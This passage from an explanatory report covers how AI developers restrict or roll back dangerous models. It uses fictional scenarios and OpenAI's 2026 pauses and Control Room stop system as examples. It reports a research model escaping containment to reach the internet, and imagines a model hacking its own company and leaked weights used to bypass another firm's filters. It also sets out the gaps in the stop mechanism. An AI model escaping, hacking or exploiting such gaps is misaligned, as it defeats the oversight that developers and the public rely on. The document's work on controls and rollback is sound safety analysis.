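For this reason, a leading proposal for responding to dangerous models after release doesn't apply to open ones. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) call the restrictions they propose "largely unenforceable" for such models. They also describe a hypothetical case in which an open model causes trouble for a closed one. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to write prompts that get past another company's filters. The second company can't fix the filters fast enough, so it withdraws its own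 model from everyone.

### Why a company might not revert

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had become abusive, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a scientific text model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had built anything on either model by then. They worry that companies will be much more hesitant to withdraw a model once thousands of other products depend on it.

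Customers could come to depend on an algorithmic fix within days. Suppose the accountancy firm's agent starts a three-week audit on the Thursday of the upgrade. If the developer reverts the following Tuesday, the older model takes over an audit it can't finish. The firm's staff have taken on other work by then, and the client's deadline is the same. A thousand firms in this position would ask the developer to keep the upgrade in place for another two weeks.

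Contracts add to the pressure. Many require the developer to keep a service available for a minimum share of the time or to fix faults within a set period, and a developer that fails to do so may owe refunds. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adding an exception for dangerous models to these contracts, so that a developer doesn't bring a model back early to avoid owing refunds.

The older version may also be missing or unsafe. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days of the GPT-5 launch because it still had the model ready. If a developer has deleted the old scaffold or changed how it stores customers' data, the old weights may no longer work with the rest of the product. Rolling back may also reopen a security hole that the upgrade closed.

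Competition could be the biggest obstacle to withdrawing a fix. If two developers have the same fix and one withdraws it, customers who depend on it can move to the other. The company that withdrew it loses money, and many of the risky agents keep running under its rival's brand. This pressure is weaker in the first weeks of the scenario, when only one developer has the fix, and grows as others copy it. A company that expects to eventually withdraw an upgrade therefore has a commercial reason to do so early.

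### Options short of withdrawal

A company that can only choose between full service and none probably won't shut a system down until the evidence is overwhelming. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore list milder measures, which they call deployment corrections. The examples on the right apply them to the Thursday upgrade.

| What the developer restricts | Examples from the proposal | For a model that can work for weeks |
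|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or keep access only for an approved list | Keep the upgrade for hospitals and remove it for new accounts |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Allow each customer one long job at a time |
| Abilities | Shorten the context window, restart sessions, filter outputs, limit autonomy | Stop every job after eight hours |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Let agents prepare payments but not send them |
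| The whole model | Withdraw it, power it off, delete it, or ban its return until an independent review | Restore Wednesday's model for everyone |

The eight-hour limit shows why these measures suit an algorithmic fix. The limit removes most of the new ability, and therefore much of the new danger, while people who only want better answers keep the upgraded model. The developer can also apply the limit in minutes if it has built the control in advance.

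The proposal also fits the scenario because it covers models that become dangerous after release. In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. Home-made agents that used to stop after a few minutes can now run continuously, and start-ups turn them into popular products. Then journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the attackers and add safeguards before it can lift the limit again.

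In the last case, a model starts giving wrong answers at night. When more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone but a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that a hack is under way, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader has written permission to shut the model down without waking anyone, and does so. The team later finds that the model itself was responsible for the hack. The company doesn't bring back an earlier version, because that version might do the same thing.

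O'Brien and colleagues want companies to plan for a shutdown before an emergency, including who can order one. A company might give that power to many people, as Toyota did on its production lines, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. They also recommend low thresholds for mild measures and high ones for drastic measures, since a false alarm that slows a few accounts does far less damage than one that shuts down a billion people's assistant.

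These cases are all fictional, and the proposal has no data on how quickly any measure works or how much harm it prevents. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that the measures depend on continuous logging and on thresholds the company has set in advance. If nobody notices a harm, the company won't know to respond with a measure such as a limit on long jobs.

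OpenAI has since put some similar measures in place. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its publicly released models and, for some risks, internal ones. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the framework's incident plan. Monitoring software, employees or users can raise an alarm, and a response team then looks for the cause, contains the problem and reports it to outsiders where necessary. OpenAI must also update the framework if a model's abilities change materially, as they presumably would after an algorithmic fix.

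### OpenAI's pauses and the 35-second stop

OpenAI had to stop its own research twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). When an alarm is raised, staff now pause the activity unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Previously, doubt about an alarm might have led to a long discussion instead of a pause.

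TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model involved.

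In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Monitoring software finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The job needs the model's next output, so it sends another request.
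3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses stored answers that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again.

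With such a stop in place on 20 September, the model could have run for about 19 minutes after it got online, instead of nearly three hours. Noticing the problem and acknowledging the alarm would have taken almost all of that time, so shortening the 35 seconds would hardly help.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem or decide what to do about it. The stop doesn't undo anything the job has already done. It works by refusing new output, so a program that an agent has already started might keep running until something else stops it.

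The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. ChatGPT and the API run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking a model down, according to 凤凰网, which doesn't say how long that takes. Rolling back a product is also harder than stopping a research job, because the product's billion users need another model to take over. For the same reason, refusing every request when the control system fails is sensible in research but could be dangerous for a hospital that relies on the model.

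Control Room is one of several changes OpenAI made after the summer's incidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safety work was not finished. If a problem shows up early enough, delaying a model is much easier than rolling it back, because there is nothing to repair.

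### Keeping rollback possible

Developers and their customers can do several things before an upgrade that make it easier to reverse.

The developer can keep the older model running for a small share of users. Its engineers then know that the model still works with the rest of the product, and they can compare its users with the upgraded ones. The developer should also keep the matching scaffold and standing instructions, and preferably more than one old version, in case the most recent of them shares the flaw.

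Memory needs versions as well. If the property manager's assistant saves a copy of its notes just before the upgrade, the firm can restore that copy on Tuesday, but it would lose anything added since, such as a tenant's new phone number. If each note were labeled with the model that wrote it, someone could review the five days of notes and keep the good ones. Separating good changes from bad is much harder when a model learns by changing its weights, because nobody can reliably remove a single lesson. The developer can keep dated copies of the weights and return to one, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. If the developer stores each customer's lessons in a separate add-on, it can discard one customer's lessons without affecting the others.

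Limiting what agents may do leaves less to repair after a rollback, and some actions are easy to delay. If an agent's deletions go into a bin that keeps files for 30 days, a rollback that takes five days, as GPT-4o's did, leaves 25 days to recover the first files deleted. Payments are harder to delay for that long, but a firm could hold payments to new suppliers for a day. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two protections for its always-on agents: rules that the owner sets and a separate check before the agent acts. After an upgrade, that check helps only if it doesn't share the agent's flaw.

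Finally, companies can rehearse rollbacks. CrowdStrike listed rollback tests among its improvements after its outage, and the failed shutdown at OpenAI shows why an untested emergency stop deserves little trust. A developer could switch 1% of its users back to the old model on a quiet day and time how long it takes. Customers need practice too, so the accountancy firm could use the older model one day a month to find out which jobs its staff can no longer finish without the new one.
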